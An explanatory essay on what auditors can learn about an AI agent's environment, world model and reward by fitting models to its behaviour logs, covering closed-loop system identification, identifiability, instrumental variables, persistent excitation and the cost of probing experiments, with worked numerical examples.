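# When a Model Fitted to an Agent's Behaviour Reveals What the Agent Learned

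## What is fitted to an agent's behaviour, and what might it show?

An AI agent is a program that acts on something outside itself, observes what happens and acts again. Examples include a coding assistant that edits files, runs the tests and edits again, and the controller of a robot arm. Developers, regulators and outside evaluators who have to judge such a system (here called auditors) often have little except a record of what it did. A common way to use the record is to fit a model to it. The auditor writes down a mathematical description with some numbers left open, then picks the numbers that make the description reproduce the recorded behaviour as closely as possible.

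Several other fields fit models to recorded behaviour in similar ways. Control engineers use data collected while a controller is running a machine to estimate how the machine responds to commands. Economists infer people's preferences and beliefs from their choices. Computer scientists use a demonstrator's actions to infer a reward, the numerical score whose long-run total an agent supposedly maximises. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews their methods alongside the economists'. In all these fields, the agent chose the recorded actions, which is an obstacle because the record then mixes facts about the world with facts about the agent's habits.

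An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Its environment is whatever its actions affect, and the environment dynamics are the rule for how the next state follows from the current state and the action. The agent and environment form a closed loop because actions depend on past observations, which depend on earlier actions. The log is the record of states, actions and outcomes produced while the agent follows its own policy.

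### The thermostat

A household thermostat is one of the simplest closed loops. It measures the room temperature, and its policy is to heat more when the room is below the target. Suppose it holds the room at 20 degrees all winter. The log then shows heating varying with the weather while the room temperature hardly moves. Anyone who looks for a relation between heating and room temperature will find almost none, and may conclude that the heater has no effect. The economist Milton Friedman used this analogy for a central bank that controls the money supply, and Rowe later popularised it as a general lesson about correlation and causation, according to *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017).

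Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, measured this pattern by simulating a controller of this kind. The controller changes its output at a rate proportional to the gap between the target and the controlled variable. The controlled variable is the output plus an outside disturbance, much as room temperature is heating plus weather. The correlation between output and controlled variable was 0.002, although the output directly causes the controlled variable. The correlation between output and disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable, and the disturbance and controlled variable are almost uncorrelated (0.043). A longer run would not have helped, because good control removes the correlation.

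*Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a blog post, describes a house whose owner sets the climate control each morning from the outdoor temperature, with small errors. If the log includes the outdoor temperature, an ordinary regression of indoor temperature on both outdoor temperature and the control setting recovers the right effects, given enough data. This works because the owner's errors make the setting vary between days with the same outdoor temperature, and comparing those days shows what the climate control does. Without these errors, the setting and the outdoor temperature would always change together, and no regression could separate their effects.

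### Four things an auditor may want to recover

The auditor may want only the policy. This is easy to estimate in situations that appear often in the log, by counting what the agent did there. A copy of the policy predicts behaviour in familiar situations but does not explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2004 result of Abbeel and Ng that a method can match a demonstrator's behaviour well enough to imitate it and still leave the demonstrator's reward undetermined.

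A different target is the true dynamics of the environment, such as how many degrees an hour of heating adds or what deleting a file does to the rest of a codebase. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) expresses the dynamics as a table of probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The agent also has a world model, which consists of its predictions about what its actions will cause. These predictions may be explicit, as in a program that plans with a simulator, or only implied by the policy. For example, a heating controller that switches on at five in the morning so that the house is warm at seven behaves as if it predicts a two-hour warm-up. The predictions may be wrong. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a pizza drone that has a harmless goal but sets the pizza down in traffic because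 its map marks a highway as the delivery address.

The last target is the reward. For the heating controller, it might be comfort minus the fuel bill. An auditor would want to know the reward and the world model separately, because faults in them call for different repairs. If the drone lands on a highway, for example, the cause could be an incorrect map or a bad goal. Behaviour alone is not, in general, enough to separate the reward from the world model, as the later discussion of reward explains.

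An agent's policy, its goals and its environment's dynamics constrain one another. Richens and colleagues point out that planning takes a goal and a model of the dynamics and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy, observed through behaviour, and a model of the dynamics, and infers the goal as a reward. Their own method infers the dynamics from a policy and its goals. Each method needs two of the three as inputs, and an auditor who supplies a wrong one will get a wrong answer for the third.

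An analyst can also easily recover a "world model" that the agent never had. Richens and colleagues give the example of a policy that picks its actions purely at random. An analyst may well be able to assign it beliefs and a utility function under which random choice is optimal, yet choosing at random requires no knowledge. Nor does an agent's success show that it is right about everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *World Models in Pieces* that an agent in a complex environment often succeeds with a completely wrong model of the dynamics that its tasks do not depend on.

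This suggests that an auditor need not care equally about every fact. Reward-relevant structure means the facts about the dynamics that change which policy is best. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) analyse a one-variable case in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*. The next state is a times the present state, plus b times the action, plus noise, and the agent wants to keep the state near zero. If the reward doesn't penalise actions, the best policy is to cancel the state with an action of −(a/b) times the state. Doubling both a and b leaves this policy unchanged, so the ratio a/b is reward-relevant but the separate values are not. If the reward does penalise actions, as when heating costs money, the best policy must weigh each action's benefit against its penalty. The separate values then matter too, so whether a fact about the environment is relevant depends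 on the reward.

### Why good prediction is not enough

The usual way to check a fitted model is to hold out part of the data during fitting, then measure how well the model predicts that part. With logs of an agent's behaviour, a model can predict the held-out data perfectly and still be badly wrong.

Wu (2026), in *Control-Channel Informativity for Koopman EDMDc under Behavior-Policy Data*, simulated a one-variable system under a fixed feedback policy and fitted a model to 800 recorded steps. The typical prediction error on the policy's own behaviour was 0.0199, about the size of the random noise in the system, so there was nothing left to improve. On actions that the policy would not have chosen, the error was 1.08. Wu then added a small random disturbance to each action and repeated the exercise. The error on the policy's own behaviour stayed practically the same, at 0.0198, and the error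 on new actions fell to 0.012. The score that an auditor would normally look at could not tell the useless model from the good one. (Under the fixed policy each action was an exact multiple of the state, which left the fit free to credit the action's effect to the state.)

The same thing happens in image classifiers, without any feedback. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60,000 pictures of coloured digits in which the hue of the ink went with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate as labels based on hue.

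Khanzadeh and colleagues separate two kinds of gap in a dataset. Some situations could have appeared but haven't yet, and more data will fill those gaps. Others never arise under the process that generates the data, and held-out examples don't help with these because they come from the same process. If two models fit the data perfectly but disagree on 40% of the possible experiments, whichever single model an auditor chooses will be wrong on at least 20% of the possible experiments in the less favourable case. Their theorem shows that, in general, the worst-case error of any method that only observes is at least half the largest such disagreement. When the gaps are permanent, this minimum error does not fall to zero as the dataset grows.

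### Terms for what the data lack

Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* if they predict exactly the same data, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. Hospital records offer a good example, since they contain a blood-test value only if a clinician ordered the test. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals where patients with similar records fare differently. One explanation is that the disease works the same way everywhere but the hospitals treat different mixes of patients. In a worked example, this difference in patients alone produces a gap of 9.6 percentage points in outcomes. The paper shows how to construct a rival explanation, in which the disease itself works differently from hospital to hospital, that generates exactly the same records.

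A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind, under the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. One observationally equivalent pair that differs in the quantity is enough to show that it is not identifiable, and the hospital pair shows this for the claim that the disease works the same way everywhere. Identifiability depends on the kind of data, however. Shahin and colleagues also proved that the claim becomes identifiable if a test captures exactly the physiology that matters for the outcome and every hospital measures it in the same way. A system can also be partly identifiable. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) proves that, for linear systems, the data determine the dynamics within the part of the system that an experiment reaches, even when they do not determine the dynamics of the whole system.

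*Excitation* is variation in the actions, beyond what the policy itself produces, that makes the data informative. The sloppy homeowner supplied some by accident, while Wu deliberately used a *probing signal*, a known disturbance that the experimenter adds to the agent's actions, commands or inputs.

*Coverage* is the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that the question concerns. A log from a house that never fell below 18 degrees does not cover the temperatures at which pipes freeze. Varying the heater setting while the house stays near 20 degrees adds excitation, but the log still does not cover those temperatures. A log that ranges from 5 to 25 degrees but contains only one heater setting for each temperature has wide coverage of states and no excitation. In Wu's larger experiments, some data-collection methods scored high on excitation but did not give the lowest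 errors on new actions.

A *confounder* is a variable that influences both the action and the outcome but is missing from the fitted model. Outdoor cold makes the heater run and also chills the room, so it is a confounder if the thermostat's log doesn't include it.

### Watching, querying and changing the environment

What an auditor can recover depends heavily on whether they can experiment on the agent or only read a log of its behaviour.

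An auditor who only watches gets the log, with whatever excitation and coverage it happens to have.

Querying means giving the policy chosen inputs and noting its actions. Someone who holds an ice cube to a thermostat's sensor learns what it does at 5 degrees without having to cool the house. This fills gaps in the data about the policy, but gives no direct evidence of how the house would respond, because only the thermostat is tested. If a capable agent accepts goals as inputs, queries can also provide evidence about its environment. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or go and find an engineer. A competent robot chooses whichever is more likely to succeed, so its choice is evidence of how likely the repair is to work, and an auditor can narrow down that probability by varying the alternatives. The method requires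 no access to the robot's internal workings, but it does assume that the robot is competent.

Changing the environment is the most informative kind of access and the hardest to interpret. The mildest version adds a probing signal to the heater's commands, which reveals the dynamics whatever the policy is. A drastic version connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Levine notes that the thermostat will then chill the room, because it calls for more cooling as the room gets colder. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar change as a test of agency. The existing thermostat does not adapt, but its designers would probably have built a different one if they had known of the change. Likewise, most policies produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward) stay fixed after training, and only retraining in the altered environment would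 change them.

It therefore matters whether the agent can take the change into account. Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse on a strip of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. If the cheese is moved to the left for a single trial, the mouse still goes right, but if it is moved permanently, the mouse learns over many trials to go left, which is evidence that the cheese was the reason for its choice. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) applies the idea to a doctor whose patients' diseases the investigator cannot observe directly. The investigator changes how common a disease is, for instance by curing it, and uses the resulting changes in the doctor's treatment policy to work out how the diseases occur together and which causes which. This kind of experiment requires an agent that learns of the change or a developer willing to retrain it.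 An outside auditor with a finished model can usually only describe the change in the agent's inputs, and then has to consider whether the agent treated the description as true.

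## Why can an agent's own data hide how its environment works?

An auditor who can only read an agent's log may fail to learn the environment's dynamics. The log may not contain enough information to determine them, or it may contain enough but the usual way of fitting a model gives a wrong answer. Control engineers have known about both problems for half a century, and they call the task of modelling a system from such data closed-loop identification. Two small systems illustrate both problems.

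### One log, two environments

Let x(t) be the state at step t, for example how far a room is from its target temperature, and let u(t) be the agent's action. The environment follows the rule

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + noise.

The number a is the fraction of the present deviation that carries over to the next step if the agent does nothing, and b is the strength of the action. The noise is a fresh random disturbance at each step. The agent's policy is u(t) = −k x(t), so it pushes against the deviation in proportion to its size. Putting the policy into the rule gives

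x(t+1) = (a − bk) x(t) + noise.

The log satisfies this equation, in which a and b appear only in the combination a − bk. If k = 0.7, an environment with a = 1.2 and b = 1 gives 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, and an environment with a = 0.85 and b = 0.5 gives 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.5. If both start from the same state and receive the same noise, their logs are identical, including the actions.

If the agent is switched off, u is always zero. Any deviation then grows by 20% at each step if a = 1.2, reaching about six times its original size after ten steps, but shrinks to a fifth of its size in the same time if a = 0.85. An auditor therefore cannot tell from this agent's log whether it is safe to turn the agent off, however long the log is.

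Every other environment with a = 0.5 + 0.7b produces the same log, including the one with a = 0.5 and b = 0, where the agent's actions do nothing. Least squares, the standard method, picks the a and b that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. Because u is always exactly −0.7 times x, those errors depend only on a − 0.7b, so many pairs tie for the smallest sum. Some software breaks such a tie by returning the pair closest to zero, here about a = 0.34 and b = −0.23. That model predicts the log as well as the true one does, but its action pushes in the wrong direction.

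Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, analyse the same ambiguity and point out that knowing the policy does not remove it. An auditor can already calculate k from the log by dividing actions by states. Knowing something about the environment does help. If we know from physics that a = 1.2, for example, then b must be (1.2 − 0.5)/0.7 = 1.

Changing the policy also helps. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, shows that data from two different values of k determine a and b uniquely, since each value supplies one equation. An agent with a deadline may make such a change itself, by reacting more or less strongly as the deadline approaches. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) proves that noiseless data from such an agent determine the dynamics exactly when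 its reactions vary enough over time. Adding a probing signal to the actions also works.

Without noise, the auditor can still conclude from the log that the present policy keeps the state under control, but not that any other value of k would. *Data informativity* (2019) gives a condition for when data are good enough to find a policy that would stabilise every environment consistent with them, which can be possible even when the environment itself is not identifiable. The noise-free log meets this condition, but the only k that works is 0.7. Under another value, k′, the state would be multiplied at each step by 0.5 + b(0.7 − k′), which is larger than 1 for some b in the family.

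It can be harder to learn how the environment works when the policy is unknown. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) describes a machine that engineers can test alone to measure how strongly and how quickly it responds. When a controller with an unknown setting is running the machine, they cannot tell how strongly the machine responds from how strongly the controller does.

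### A fit that returns the policy

Suppose now that the actions do vary for reasons other than the state, so that the log contains the missing information. Ordinary regression can still give the wrong answer. Let each entry in the log be a settled reading, taken after agent and environment have finished reacting to each other:

y = b u + v

u = −k y + r

Here y is the outcome, v is an outside disturbance, and r is the part of the action that does not come from feedback, such as a change of target. Assume that r and v are unrelated and average zero. Solving the two equations together gives

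y = (b r + v) / (1 + bk)

u = (r − k v) / (1 + bk).

The policy reacts to y, which contains the disturbance v, so the action u depends on v. Regression incorrectly treats v as noise unrelated to u.

To see the size of the error, write R for the variance of r and V for the variance of v. With unlimited data, a regression of y on u returns the covariance of y and u divided by the variance of u. The factors of (1 + bk)² cancel, which leaves

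estimate = (bR − kV) / (R + k²V).

With b = 1, k = 0.5 and V = 1, the true effect of the action is +1, but the estimate is −1/k = −2 if r is absent. In that case u = −0.5y, which is equivalent to y = −2u, so the fit just recovers the agent's policy, rearranged. When r has variance 0.5, the estimate is 0 and the action appears to do nothing. The estimate rises to 0.4 when the variance is 1 and to 0.93 when it is 10.

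The formula is a weighted average of the true effect b and the inverted policy −1/k, with weight R/(R + k²V) on b. It doesn't depend on the number of log entries, so a longer log makes the estimate more precise without reducing its bias. To bring the error down to 0.01, r would need about 75 times the variance of the disturbance. The formula also explains the thermostat. When R is zero, the estimate is −1/k, which approaches zero as k grows, so a strong controller's actions look useless.

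The remedy is to use r as what economists call an instrument, a variable that moves the action, has no connection with v, and reaches the outcome only through the action. The covariance of y with r is bR/(1 + bk), and the covariance of u with r is R/(1 + bk). Dividing the first by the second gives b exactly, whatever the size of R. At R = 0.5, where regression returned 0, both covariances are one third and the ratio is 1.

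A weak instrument makes this estimate less precise. With 1,000 independent entries, the typical error is about 0.07 when R is 0.5 and about 0.47 when R is 0.01. The auditor also needs a record of r. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) gets this record by adding a known random signal to the actions and using it as the instrument. The auditor then doesn't have to observe the agent's own contribution to the action separately.

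The system with x(t) avoided this bias because its noise arrives after the agent has acted and is independent from one step to the next, so the action cannot have responded to it. Bias appears when a disturbance the agent reacted to still affects the outcome. *Estimating Closed-Loop Multiple-Input Single-Output Dynamic Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which part of the disturbance becomes predictable from the recorded variables and the fitted dynamics may wrongly include that part.

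### Three ways to fit data from a closed loop

Gustavsson and colleagues sort the available methods into direct, indirect and joint input-output identification. They differ in what the auditor must already know.

The direct approach fits outcomes to actions as if there were no feedback. It requires no knowledge of the policy, but it usually requires a correct description of the noise. Suppose the action takes effect one step later, so that y(t) = b u(t−1) + v(t), with b = 1 and the same policy as before. Let the disturbance v persist, so that each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus fresh noise, and let r and v both have variance 1. Regressing y(t) on u(t−1) alone gives an estimate of 0.81 for b. An auditor who knows that the disturbance persists in this way can add y(t−1) and u(t−2) to the regression, which together determine v(t−1). The estimate of b is then 1, because only the fresh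 noise is left unexplained, and no earlier action can have responded to it.

*Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), teaching material from Linköping University, shows how misleading a direct fit can be. It supplies 10,000 measurements from a system under feedback. A model with the correct structure for the dynamics but no noise model differs greatly from the true system, and adding a suitable noise model brings it very close. Spectral analysis, which estimates the response separately at each frequency, shows a peak that does not exist in the system. The uncertainty around this peak is low, so error bars would not reveal the mistake. Enqvist's lecture on the subject in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* gives a formula for the bias of the direct approach. The bias is small wherever the noise model is accurate, feedback supplies little of the action's variation, or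 the disturbance is weak compared with the action.

In the indirect approach, the auditor fits outcomes to r without using the actions, treating agent and environment as one system, and then uses the known policy to work out the environment's share. In the settled example, a regression of y on r returns g = b/(1 + bk), which is two thirds. Rearranging gives b = g/(1 − gk), which is 1 when k = 0.5. Because r is unrelated to the disturbance, this works even with a crude noise model. But the auditor needs a record of r and an accurate description of the policy. An auditor who believes that k is 0.6 will get 1.11 instead of 1. Enqvist warns that real controllers depart from their written formulas, for example when an action hits its upper limit, and that each departure makes the estimate less accurate. For an agent whose policy is a large neural network, there may be no short formula.

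Bias from feedback is harder to remove when the system is nonlinear. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) fits neural networks by an indirect method and notes that the estimates are guaranteed to converge to the truth only in the linear case. For nonlinear systems, the method reduces the bias without removing it.

In the joint input-output approach, the auditor treats both the action and the outcome as results of r and the noise. One version estimates the effect of r on each, then divides the effect on the outcome by the effect on the action. In the settled example both effects are two thirds, so the ratio is again 1. This is the same calculation as using r as an instrument. A two-stage version first predicts the actions from r, then fits the outcomes to those predicted actions, which the disturbance does not affect.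 The auditor does not need to know the policy, and Pelckmans notes that the joint approach can recover it along with the environment. Most versions need a record of r, and Enqvist notes that the estimates usually vary more than those from a direct fit with a good noise model.

None of these approaches can identify the environment from the log in which u is always −0.7x. The indirect and joint methods have no r to use, and the direct method still leaves different models fitting the log equally well. The methods' advantages concern bias, but the problem with this log is a lack of information.

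### When an auditor can ignore the feedback

Several common methods fail under feedback, which had left engineers unsure whether closed-loop data could be used at all. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström addressed this doubt in *Identification of processes in closed loop*, the 1977 journal version of the 1976 paper. They showed that prediction error methods, a family of direct methods, give correct answers in many cases. These methods choose the model that most accurately forecasts the next outcome from everything recorded so far.

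Success requires a model flexible enough to describe both the true dynamics and the true noise. It also requires informative data and a delay somewhere in the loop, which the settled readings above lacked. For linear systems, Gustavsson and colleagues showed that the data can be uninformative only if the actions follow from the recorded outcomes by a fixed linear rule with no randomness, such as u = −0.7x. Adding an independent signal to every action always breaks such a rule. Switching between policies can also break it, and with one action and one outcome, two suitably different policies are enough.

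A more complicated policy may provide the information without any intervention. Suppose the agent reacts to the previous state as well, with u(t) = −0.7x(t) − 0.1x(t−1). The log then follows

x(t+1) = (a − 0.7b) x(t) − 0.1b x(t−1) + noise,

and the coefficient on x(t−1) reveals b. Mišković, Karimi and colleagues, in *Closed-loop Identification of Multivariable Systems*, confirm that a sufficiently complex controller can make outside excitation unnecessary. They add that the noise must then supply all the variation, so an accurate answer may take an unreasonably long record.

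This calculation assumes that the environment has no memory beyond the present state. With a = 1.2 and b = 1, the log follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.1x(t−1) + noise. An environment that followed this equation by itself and ignored the agent's actions would produce an identical log. Gustavsson and colleagues give a general version of this example and conclude that an auditor has to know in advance how complex the environment is. An auditor cannot tell from the log alone whether the environment was identifiable. A fit can therefore have a single best answer and still be wrong, which may be the paper's most awkward result for auditors.

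Gustavsson and colleagues are more optimistic about accuracy. They dispute an assumption engineers often made, that feedback produces poor data because it keeps the outcome steady. They argue that a fair comparison lets the outcome vary equally in experiments with and without feedback, since safety or production usually limits that variation. In a simple case that they solved exactly, the best experiment under such a limit combines feedback with an added random signal, and no experiment without feedback can match it, apart from one special case.

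They also report a test at sea on a 255,000-tonne tanker to model how the ship's heading responds to the rudder. One run lasted 78 minutes without feedback. The other lasted 59 minutes, with a simple autopilot steering and a disturbance added to the rudder. The heading varied only a quarter as much with the autopilot on, yet the two fitted models were similar and about equally precise. In a laboratory experiment with a ball on a tilting bar, feedback was unavoidable because the ball quickly rolls off without it.

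By the late 1990s engineers had many methods to choose from. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) shows that most of the prediction error methods are the same procedure with the models of the dynamics and the noise written in different ways, and derives their behaviour with unlimited data from a common theory. On this view, choosing a method largely means choosing which assumption to depend on. An auditor who trusts the noise model can fit directly, and one who has an exact copy of the policy and a record of r can use the indirect method.

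### Acting on a biased fit

How much harm a biased model does depends on how it is used. *On a closed-loop identification challenge in feedback optimization* (Løvland, Imsland and Grimstad, 2025) studies a case in which another program uses the model to choose its actions. Feedback optimisation adjusts a plant's settings step by step to lower a known cost. It measures the outcomes, but to choose the direction of each step it also needs a model of how each setting affects each outcome. Operators often have years of records from which to fit that model, but those records come from an earlier control strategy that also reacted to outcomes.

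Løvland and colleagues prove that, as the record grows without limit, a direct least-squares fit approaches a weighted mixture of the true response and the inverse of the old controller. This extends the formula for the settled example to several settings and outcomes at once. The unrecorded disturbance is a confounder, and the weights depend on how much the disturbance varied compared with the old strategy's targets.

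Despite this error, the optimiser can still reach the best settings if its model gets the size of an effect wrong but the direction right, because it keeps measuring the real outcome. Its steps must also be small enough. With one setting and one outcome, the direction is the sign of the estimate. In the settled example above, the sign changes when r has variance 0.5, where the estimate is 0. Below that variance, the estimate is negative, so every step meant to lower the cost raises it, and the optimiser moves further and further from the best setting.

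With several settings, the corresponding condition is that the fitted response agrees well enough with the true one in every direction. Løvland and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two settings and two outcomes, where the cost was the sum of the squared outcomes. They fitted the model to 5,000 records from the old controller and repeated this with different amounts of disturbance. Their theory guarantees reaching the optimum if the disturbance's variance is below about 13.7, compared with variances of 2 and 3 for the two targets. Every run below that threshold reached the optimum. Some of the less noisy runs above the threshold also reached it, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

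The disturbance therefore had to vary several times as much as the targets before the guarantee no longer held. According to the theory, the optimiser also converges when the old controller tracked its targets perfectly, as long as the targets varied at all. With one setting and one outcome, however, the fitted effect is smaller than the true one. An auditor who reports that fitted effect as a fact about the environment has no live measurements to correct it.

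## How much probing is needed before the data identify the environment?

In the main example, the auditor cannot determine a and b from the log because every action is exactly −0.7 times the state. Any departure from that rule adds information, but a very small one may add so little that the auditor would need years of data. Engineers therefore ask whether the data vary enough to identify the environment in principle, and how long the record must be to overcome the noise.

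### Persistent excitation

In the example, a model predicts the next state from the current state x and the action u. If two environments differ by p in a and by q in b, their predictions differ by px + qu at each step. We can distinguish them from the log only if this difference is nonzero at some step.

*Persistent excitation* is the requirement that the data separate every such pair. To check it, the auditor averages x², xu and u² over the log and puts the results in a matrix M with rows (mean x², mean xu) and (mean xu, mean u²). This matrix gives the average of (px + qu)² for any p and q. The data are persistently exciting if M is positive definite, meaning that this average is above zero unless p and q are both zero. The smallest eigenvalue of M is the lowest value the average takes when p² + q² = 1, so it measures how well the data separate the hardest pair of environments to tell apart.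 With more predictors, M contains the average product of every predictor with itself and with every other.

Under the policy u = −0.7x, choosing p = 0.7 and q = 1 gives 0.7x + u = 0 at every step, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero. If the auditor adds a probing signal e to each action, the same combination equals e. With noise of standard deviation 1 and probing of standard deviation 0.1, the smallest eigenvalue rises to about 0.007, while the largest is about 2. The data now identify the environment, but one combination of a and b is much harder to estimate than the other.

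Another definition uses only the actions. Suppose each run of L consecutive actions in the record is a column of a matrix. *A note on persistency of excitation* (Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues, 2005) calls the actions persistently exciting of order L if the rows of this matrix are linearly independent, meaning that no fixed linear rule connects every L consecutive actions. A constant action has order 1, because each value equals the one before. A sine wave has order 2, because each value follows from the previous two. A random signal has any order that the record is long enough to test.

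### The fundamental lemma

Willems and colleagues used this definition to work out when a single record contains everything a system can do. Engineers call their theorem the fundamental lemma. It applies to a linear system whose rules do not change over time, and it has three further conditions:

- The system is controllable, so suitable actions can steer it from any past behaviour to any possible future behaviour, given enough time.
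- The record is exact, with no noise.
- The actions are persistently exciting of order L + n, where n is the number of state variables.

Any L-step stretch that the system could produce is then a weighted sum of L-step stretches in the record. If L is longer than the system's memory, the record also fully determines the system's equations. For one state variable and one action, as few as five measurements can be enough, according to Willems and colleagues' formula.

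They found it somewhat surprising that the actions must have order L + n when the stretches are only L steps long. The main example without noise shows why the extra order is needed. To determine a and b from the states and actions, the lemma requires actions of order 2. Suppose a = 1.2 and b = 1, and the agent repeats a constant action c, which has order 1. From most starting states, the state changes and two steps are enough to calculate a and b. But if the state starts at −5c, it stays there, and every step in the log gives the same equation, which is not enough to determine both a and b.

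Feedback always produces this unlucky match between state and action. Without noise, the policy u = −0.7x halves the action at each step, which is again a signal of order 1. The same actions would reveal both a and b from any other starting state, but this never happens because the policy calculates its actions from the state.

Noise can make such a log look more informative than it is. It makes the actions vary randomly, so on their own they are persistently exciting of every order. But the lemma does not apply to a noisy record, and the smallest eigenvalue of M is still zero. An auditor therefore has to check the states and actions together.

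### Repairing the example

Suppose the auditor obtains a second log, in which the agent follows the gentler policy u = −0.4x. The state's coefficient is then a − 0.4b, and the log gives 0.8 for it. Together the logs give two equations:

a − 0.7b = 0.5

a − 0.4b = 0.8

Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.3b = 0.3, so b = 1 and a = 1.2. The rival environment with a = 0.85 and b = 0.5 would have given 0.65 under the new policy, so the second log rules it out.

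With noise, the logs give only estimates of 0.5 and 0.8. To estimate b, the auditor divides the difference between these estimates by 0.3, which more than triples the error in that difference. The auditor needs about 4,900 steps under each policy to estimate b with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 0.05. If the second policy were u = −0.6x, closer to the original, the auditor would need about 56,000 steps under each.

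The auditor could instead keep the original policy and add a random signal e(t) to each action. The state then follows

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + b e(t) + noise.

The auditor knows the probing signal e(t), which is unrelated to the state and the noise. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and the probing has standard deviation s, the standard error of b after N steps is 1/(s√N). With s = 0.1, reducing this to 0.05 takes 40,000 steps. The same log gives a much more precise estimate of a − 0.7b, with a standard error of about 0.004, because the noise alone moves the state enough to estimate this combination.

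Some questions need less precision, such as whether it is safe to switch the agent off. To answer that, the auditor has to know whether *a* is above 1. After about 11,000 steps of the same probing, the estimate of *a* is three standard errors above 1.

Stronger probing shortens the experiment but disturbs the environment more:

| Standard deviation of probing | Steps for an error of 0.05 in b | Increase in the state's variance |
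|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 40,000 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 25% |
| 1 | 400 | 100% |

The product of the number of steps and the increase in variance is the same in every row. In this example, the accuracy therefore requires a fixed total disturbance, and the auditor chooses only how to spread it over time. A long experiment with weak probing is better if large deviations are dangerous, but the auditor needs stronger probing if the environment may change within a few thousand steps.

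Probing also disturbs the state less here than switching to the gentler policy. With s = 0.2, probing takes 10,000 steps, about as many as the two logs together, and raises the state's variance by 4%, while the variance across the two logs averages 54% more than under the original policy alone. Switching to a stronger policy, u = −x, would hold the state steadier than the original policy does and take about 15,000 steps in all, but the agent would have to take larger actions. *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* (Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, 2009) describes research on "least costly" experiments, which are designed to reach a given accuracy while minimising the experiment's length, the disturbance, or a combination of the two.

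These calculations assume a linear environment, where a small signal near the target is enough to show how the system behaves everywhere. In a nonlinear environment, the signal may have to be large enough to reach other states. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* tests this on a simulated robot that moves on a plane against nonlinear drag, using training data without measurement noise. When the random signal added to the controller's commands had a standard deviation of 1, a neural model fitted by a direct method behaved properly under the controller but scored −28 without it, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always predicting the average scores 0. At standard deviations of 5 and above, the direct methods performed about as well as the indirect ones.

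### Information from ordinary operation

An agent's ordinary work may produce enough variation to identify the environment without a deliberate experiment. If its target changes for outside reasons, the changes act on the system much as probing does, provided they are unrelated to the noise. A policy that changes partway through the log can supply the two equations above. If neither happens, the information has to come from the form of the policy.

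Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for this case. They considered one action and one outcome, under a fixed linear policy with no randomness and no outside signal.

For a common class of such systems, a short calculation gives the condition. Suppose each outcome depends on the previous n_y outcomes, on n_u earlier actions and on fresh noise, and that each action takes d extra steps to have any effect. The policy calculates each action from the present outcome, the p_y outcomes before it and the p_u actions before it. This formula is a linear rule that the log always obeys. If every term in some shifted copy of the rule is also one of the environment's predictors, the auditor can add any multiple of that copy to the model without changing a single prediction. The log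 therefore identifies the environment exactly when no copy fits, which means that

p_u ≥ n_u or p_y + d ≥ n_y.

(This assumes that the policy's formula has no redundant terms that would cancel.) The policy u = −0.7x fails in the main example, where n_y and n_u are both 1 and the other three numbers are 0. If the action took one more step to work, however, d would be 1 and the same policy would pass. The log would then follow

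x(t+1) = a x(t) − 0.7b x(t−1) + noise,

and its two coefficients reveal a and b.

This can be much more informative than weak probing. With a = 1.2, b = 1 and the extra delay, reducing the error in b to 0.05 takes only about 420 steps. Under the earlier policy that also reacts to the previous state, u(t) = −0.7x(t) − 0.1x(t−1), it takes about 40,000 steps in the original environment because the extra term is so small. To apply the condition, the auditor must know the delay and the length of the environment's memory in advance.

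Agents can usually take more than one kind of action, and an auditor may not be able to vary the target of each one. An early result seemed to require varying them all. According to that result, a system with several actions and outcomes under a fixed policy is "strongly system identifiable" if and only if every reference signal (an outside input such as a target) is persistently exciting. Bazanella and colleagues report that some engineers therefore believed they had to excite every reference.

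They show that exciting every reference is unnecessary. Exciting one can be enough, although exciting more can shorten the experiment. The old definition demanded more than an experimenter needs, so they replace it with two requirements. Two different sets of parameter values must not describe the same system, and two different models in the chosen set must not make identical predictions on the data. If both requirements hold and the true system is in the set, unlimited data give a single correct answer.

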